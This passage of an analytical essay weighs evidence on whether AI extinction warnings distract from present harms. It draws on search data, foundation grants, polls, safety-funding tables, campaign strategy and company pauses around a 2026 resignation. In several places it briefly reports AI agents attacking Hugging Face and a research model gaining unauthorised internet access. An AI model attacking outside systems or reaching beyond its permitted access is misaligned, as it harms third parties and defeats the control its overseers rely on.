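The experiments also can't show how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that they are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A participant could rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas editors, legislators and funders do have to choose. Scientists, donors or party leaders may also influence those choices, so steady public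 concern doesn't guarantee action on present harms.

### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Erich Grunewald's *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023) looked for evidence that attention had shifted away from current harms after extinction warnings multiplied that spring ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms. He complained that both sides kept asserting their views on whether x-risk was a distraction without looking for evidence.

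President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. It would probably have neglected these harms if the government had been preoccupied with extinction. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy between June and November of that year, but these are weaker evidence because introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time.

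Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He cites the executive order as one of many cases in which campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms helped each other, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

Grunewald treats the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as evidence against his own conclusion. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments could better address present harms. Grunewald finds this reasonable, because an international meeting suits dangers that are global by nature.

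The summit is the clearest example of topics competing for a fixed number of places, since a roundtable on extinction takes a place that could have gone to one on bias. But the government might not have held a summit without the extinction warnings, in which case the warnings gave campaigners against present harms one roundtable they would not otherwise have had.

**Searches.** Grunewald also studied Google searches from January 2022 onwards. His model assumes that interest in AI generally affects how many people search for existential risk, and that both affect searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias. In simplified form:

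interest in a topic = a × interest in existential risk + b × interest in AI + other causes

The number a is the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the topic. If a is negative, existential risk is drawing interest away. Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much interest in a subject normally varies. The last column of the table compares the months after spring 2023 with those between ChatGPT's release and that spring.

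| Search topic | Estimated effect (a) | 95% interval | Change after the spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

The model predicts that if interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation and interest in AI stays the same, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rise by 0.3 standard deviations. That would take them from the middle of their usual range to a level they are below about 62% of the time. The same rise would take searches for copyright down to a level they are below only about 38% of the time.

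Searches for copyright rose a great deal after the spring of 2023. If the model is right, they would have risen even more without the interest in extinction. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss such crowding out.

Grunewald found that existential risk did not draw interest from present harms. He names copyright as the one possible exception, but his figures show that AI ethics is another, because its interval also lies entirely below zero, though the effect is small. Across the 14 people, organisations and subjects he tested, the effect was clearly negative for two, clearly positive for two, and could have been zero for the other ten.

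The model works only if the "other causes" of interest in existential risk are unrelated to those of interest in each topic. A televised Senate hearing could easily violate this assumption by sending viewers to look up both extinction and the Algorithmic Justice League. The model would then attribute searches caused by the hearing to the extinction warnings. People also search for "copyright" because of music, photographs and much else, so Grunewald calls the result for that term fairly uninformative. The model even implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who warn about it. Grunewald accepts that the model is inaccurate and the evidence weak.

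Critics who focus on present harms gained followers on X at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. The follower counts of Meredith Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender all jumped suddenly around then. But all three had publicly criticised the extinction warnings, so some of their new followers may have come for that criticism rather than to learn about bias or surveillance.

Funding is a better test, because a funder who gives to one group has less left for others. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also increased its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms, from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised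 more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

Grunewald's list covers only the Ford and MacArthur foundations, both of which already supported this work. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the warnings. In 2021, MacArthur gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million for two years, and the list contains no later MacArthur grant to the institute. Funders less committed to the subject might have behaved differently, and a slower shift of money would not have shown up by December 2023.

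Some people defend extinction warnings by pointing out that environmentalists rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald doubts that this comparison proves much. He thinks few environmentalists care only about present harms, so few have reason to complain, whereas many people who work on AI's present harms reject the extinction warnings altogether.

### September 2026

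The coverage of extinction risk after Coxon's resignation was a far larger test than showing people five headlines on a screen. No count of that month's news about jobs, data centres or bias has turned up, so it is unclear whether coverage of those subjects fell.

Reporters still covered other harms. On 16 September, two days after ABC and NBC led their evening news with AI, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered a poll on AI's environmental effects. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, presented the poll's findings the same day, including public concern about electricity prices, power cuts and water supplies. On 24 September, Branko Marcetic wrote in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needed to wait for a catastrophe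 to see the damage AI was doing. The extinction warnings gave him a reason to write about present harms instead of drawing his attention away from them. But a few articles can't show whether total coverage of other harms rose or fell.

Polls show no obvious drop in concern about present harms. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said of its September poll that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. That question covered AI's risks in general, so the answers don't show which risks people had in mind.

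ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported another poll on 21 October, six weeks after Coxon's post. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In March, Quinnipiac had found that 65% opposed a local data centre. The pollsters and questions differ, so the results don't show that opposition grew, but a large fall after the extinction coverage seems unlikely.

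The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already collects much of the data needed for a proper test. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports of harm from AI into 14 themes, including privacy, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how coverage shifts between them. It came out in February, seven months before Coxon resigned. Researchers could repeat the analysis for the autumn and compare the weeks before and after 8 September, much as Sisco and colleagues used the arrival of Covid.

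They would need the number of reports on each theme as well as its share of coverage, since the share can fall while the number rises. Coverage of bias would also be a better test than coverage of data centres, because dozens of towns and counties were about to vote on data centres in November, which gave reporters a reason to write about them whatever Coxon had said.

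## What people do when they believe the danger is neglected

People's beliefs about how much attention a danger gets affect what they do, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Someone who thinks almost nobody is working on a deadly danger has a strong reason to donate money or devote a career to reducing it, while someone who thinks predictions of doom already drown out everything else has a reason to fight those predictions.

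### Funders

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed this test around 2013 for a project that later became Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the test into a formula in late 2014, with these definitions:

- Importance is the good done for each per cent of the problem that people solve.
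- Tractability is the per cent of the problem they solve for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

Multiplying the three makes the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done by an extra dollar:

good done / extra $ = (good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra $)

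A $10 million donation adds 10% to a field that spends $100 million a year, but only 1% to a field that spends $1 billion. If each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of either problem, the donation solves 1% of the problem in the smaller field and 0.1% in the larger one. If the problems are equally important, the donation does ten times as much good in the smaller field.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that extra money does less in a crowded field because people take the best opportunities first. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons. Some funders may have considered AI catastrophe and found it improbable, or found nothing useful to pay for. A donor can also make almost any problem look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by a critic within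 effective altruism, argues that the movement gives neglectedness too much weight.

The field of AI safety has been growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the main grantmakers. Many of its figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
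| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total is too high, because Coefficient Giving's billion covers all catastrophic risks and some money is counted twice as it passes through two funders. But the list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

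On these figures, a $10 million donation would have added about 1.8% to the field's funding in 2025 and about 0.5% in 2026. If importance and tractability stayed the same, an extra dollar in 2026 does less than a third of the good it did in 2025. People who joined when the field was tiny may still call it neglected out of habit.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. By one rough count, about 1,100 people worked on it full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem with $1 billion a year is ten times as crowded as one with 1,000 full-time staff, so AI safety now looks much more crowded when measured by money than by people. Funders are short of staff too. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people for its work on AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving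 invited people to found new AI safety organisations and offered them from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which suggests it has more money than good projects to fund.

A subject can be famous and still have too little work done on it, because reading about extinction takes a minute, whereas a new safety organisation needs a founder, trained researchers and a funder who has time to assess it. Most of the money has also come from people who were already convinced. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been involved for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

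More money may be coming from the AI companies themselves. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and charities for global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), published in July, uses a model to estimate how much of the new wealth could reach AI safety after donors have sold their shares and chosen their causes, and how much the field could use well.

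*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face. It adds that if much of the next wave of such funding comes from AI shares, the people who check AI companies will depend on those companies doing well.

Whether $1.85 billion is a lot depends on the size of the danger. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, the best level of spending on AI risk is at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and in some scenarios it is above 20% of GDP, according to Stanford GSB (2026). The grantmakers' total is about 0.6% of the $310 billion. Any such model depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured either. Someone who puts the risk near zero could use the same reasoning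 to conclude that AI safety already gets too much money.

### Publicity or quiet work with officials

Campaigners who believe the danger is neglected disagree about whose attention they need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades on technical research. In January 2024 its leaders announced that they would put policy and public communication first, because they no longer expected researchers to learn how to control very powerful AI in time. They wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book, published in 2025, for the general public.

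An international halt is hard to reach through private meetings, because officials would have to defy rich companies, and few will do that for a subject their voters never mention. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. In *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another campaigner wants activists to go to unions, churches and town halls and look for aims they share with the people there.

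In September 2025, two weeks before the book came out, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued against a mass movement. Leicht thinks AI safety has two political advantages, genuine public support and a reputation for expertise, and that a mass movement would put both at risk.

His first reason is that useful policies change with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed when it is dropped. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. A movement to prevent extinction has no such guide, because nobody can see the risk go down.

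Leicht also expects other grievances to displace concern about catastrophe. To draw a large crowd, organisers would need people who are angry about jobs, pollution or rich technology companies, and those people might reasonably want laws that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Leicht worries most about how officials would react if they thought campaigners had manufactured public anger. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht believes they did so because the opposition looked genuine. He says senior officials already watch where AI safety money goes and dismiss advice they can trace to its big funders. If funders paid for a movement, officials could dismiss ordinary voters in the same way.

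The Senate vote only partly supports Leicht. It shows that politicians respond to opposition they believe is real, but it was also a victory for popular pressure, channelled by well-known populists such as Steve Bannon, rather than for quiet expert advice. Leicht recommends small organisations with a narrow cause, such as artists worried about copyright, so he is not asking everyone to stay out of public view.

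Some funders share his caution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators have said they don't want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

### Extinction or everyday harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, argues that campaigners will build a movement by talking about AI's harm to jobs and children, not about extinction. It also argues that public anger over jobs and children may lead governments to pass rules that also protect against catastrophe.

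Trippenbach and his colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

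Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also did well, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

Some people who believe the danger is neglected offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they have no personal experience of an AI takeover to relate it to. Those who offer these explanations argue that nuclear campaigners didn't face the last problem, because people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

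Google searches show the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed very low overall, and the British AI summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

A story about one teenager could lead to broad rules. Politicians who want to stop chatbots harming children might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for companies, and regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The paper acknowledges that politicians could instead settle for parental controls alone.

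The message test has limits. Participants had to choose between messages, so some theme had to come last even if all six worked. The test also measured what people said would make them act, and people often don't do what they say. In focus groups, participants cared about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, which is a problem for the winning theme. One of the better-performing themes, weapons of mass destruction, is itself a catastrophic AI risk, so the results count more against messages in which AI escapes control and kills everyone than against other catastrophe messages.

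The paper acknowledges that the psychological explanations are borrowed from other subjects. The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 surveys fit them poorly, because people became more worried, not less, right after reading about human extinction from AI.

Campaigners had a better reply a year after the test, when *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that public attention to AI risk had surged after Coxon's resignation. His message was about extinction and didn't mention children or jobs. The test couldn't have predicted the surge because it used brief anonymous lines, and much of the force of September's warnings came from who gave them.

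Attention doesn't necessarily produce a movement, though, and the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem stayed at about 1%. The paper's theory better explains the November votes on data centres, where people acted on concerns about their electricity bills and water supply. But those votes also show how concrete campaigns can stall, because refusing a data centre doesn't make anyone test an AI model.

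One campaigner argues in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* for opening with something else, and cites polling in which 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers. That may be good advice about which topic to raise first. It is riskier for a campaigner whose real fear is extinction to speak only of jobs, because that is misleading and opponents will say so when they find out. In a discussion of *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a post welcoming calls to reframe AI safety, one reader answered that survival might be an unfashionable cause but "it's still the thing I care about".

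### Company staff

Employees of AI companies who think the danger is neglected can speak out, resign, or stay and work quietly. Some Anthropic employees spoke out in September without leaving, as Nolan reported. An employee who speaks out has current inside knowledge and can speak again, but only as long as the employer tolerates it. Someone who resigns is free to say more, though their inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

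On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed a letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once told himself the catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He thinks safety teams inside the companies are not doing enough to slow the race, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejects the arguments that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must get there before less moral rivals.

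Bengio acknowledges that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in their leaving, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI. He says it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

The case for staying depends on who, if anyone, would fill the job. If a careful safety researcher leaves and the company hires a less careful one, the race continues with worse safety. If the company can't fill the job, the checks that researcher did on its models may not get done at all. Bengio's advice is more convincing for people who make models more capable, as Coxon did, because a company that can't replace them will move more slowly. It would also work better if many people left together, since companies can replace one researcher far more easily than a hundred.

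Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen whatever they did, so they tried to make their own part safe. If enough of them believe the race will happen regardless, it becomes true, since each person stays because everyone else is staying.

Some staff leave an AI company but keep checking its work. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. A job like this offers both independence and inside access only if companies let evaluators see enough.

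### Opponents who think doom already dominates

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has complained for years about gloomy talk about AI. In January 2026 he told the *No Priors* podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He argued that when 90% of the messaging is about doom, people become too frightened to invest in making AI safer and more useful.

Huang's 90% is far above what researchers have found in the press. In the 27-country study of news from 2022 to 2024, about 2.8% of articles about AI mentioned existential risk as a harm. Even if that share had grown tenfold by the time Huang spoke, it would have been under a third. He may also have been thinking of speeches, podcasts and posts, which nobody has counted. But his main claim, that fear reduces investment in safety, also looks doubtful, since spending on AI safety roughly tripled in 2026.

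Others see a conspiracy. On 14 September Bass (2026) wrote on X that funders whose wealth depends on Anthropic's shares were paying for an "AI Doom Machine" that grew louder as the company grew richer. He doesn't show that any funder's shareholding changed what a researcher or journalist wrote. Stan more carefully describes a related conflict of interest, which is real. Pollard notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally. A funder who mainly wanted Anthropic's shares to rise would be unwise to support people who want to ban its most important product.

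AI companies and investors have also put money into elections. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how they copied the cryptocurrency industry by setting up super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. The best known, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

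The super PAC spending is poor evidence that the donors believe talk of doom dominates the debate, because companies would oppose expensive rules even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The belief is still useful to them, since a politician can more easily vote against a safety rule after hearing that hysteria produced it. Campaigners for safety rules can point to the super PACs as proof that their side is outspent and neglected, and ask for more money.

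### Whether attention has led to action

Companies and governments took several steps in the months around Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Came before the resignation |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
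| About 1 October | The UN Security Council hears from Altman, Amodei and Bengio | Recent AI incidents |
| 23 November | The UN secretary-general calls for a global framework within a year | The risks of AI |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Security and alignment |

All but the first of the pauses came after the publicity, but the publicity may not have caused them. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer, and incidents like that could have led to both the headlines and the pauses. If so, the pauses might have happened even if Coxon had left without saying anything.

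Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. That pause can't have been a response to Coxon, but the second began twelve days after he resigned. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, attributed the second pause to the research model's internet access, which would have been a good reason to stop at any time. Public alarm may still have made that pause longer or easier to defend to investors.

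Publicity is more likely to have influenced Anthropic's delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he had called for a slowdown on 12 September, while the story was leading the news. But he gave security and alignment as his reasons, and the announcement came almost twelve weeks after the resignation. Only the company's internal discussions could show whether he would have delayed without the coverage.

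The delay was also small. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Nothing obliges Anthropic to repeat it. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that the company had earlier dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

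Governments have mostly talked. Al Jazeera (2026), in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, reported that António Guterres wanted the framework to have independent oversight, but his call binds no government. In June 2023 he had already backed an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, so September's coverage didn't give him the idea, though it may have helped him to set a deadline.

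In October, Hinton, Bengio and 400 scientists asked for an international regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches publicly. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, connected their letter to several recent cybersecurity incidents. Bengio had also gone to the Security Council to discuss incidents. People who wanted governments to act were relying on things AI systems had already done, which are easier to present to diplomats than a probability of extinction.

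September's publicity also can't explain the growth in funding, which began earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published recommendations for about $63 million in grants on 30 September, but it had closed applications in April. Coefficient Giving opened its call for founders on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, and a programme of that size takes more than a day to design.

Benton's essay is a rare case in which someone says exactly what the publicity changed. He had left Anthropic about two weeks before he published it on 11 September and had meant to explain his decision at some point. He wrote that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now", so the publicity led him to explain sooner.
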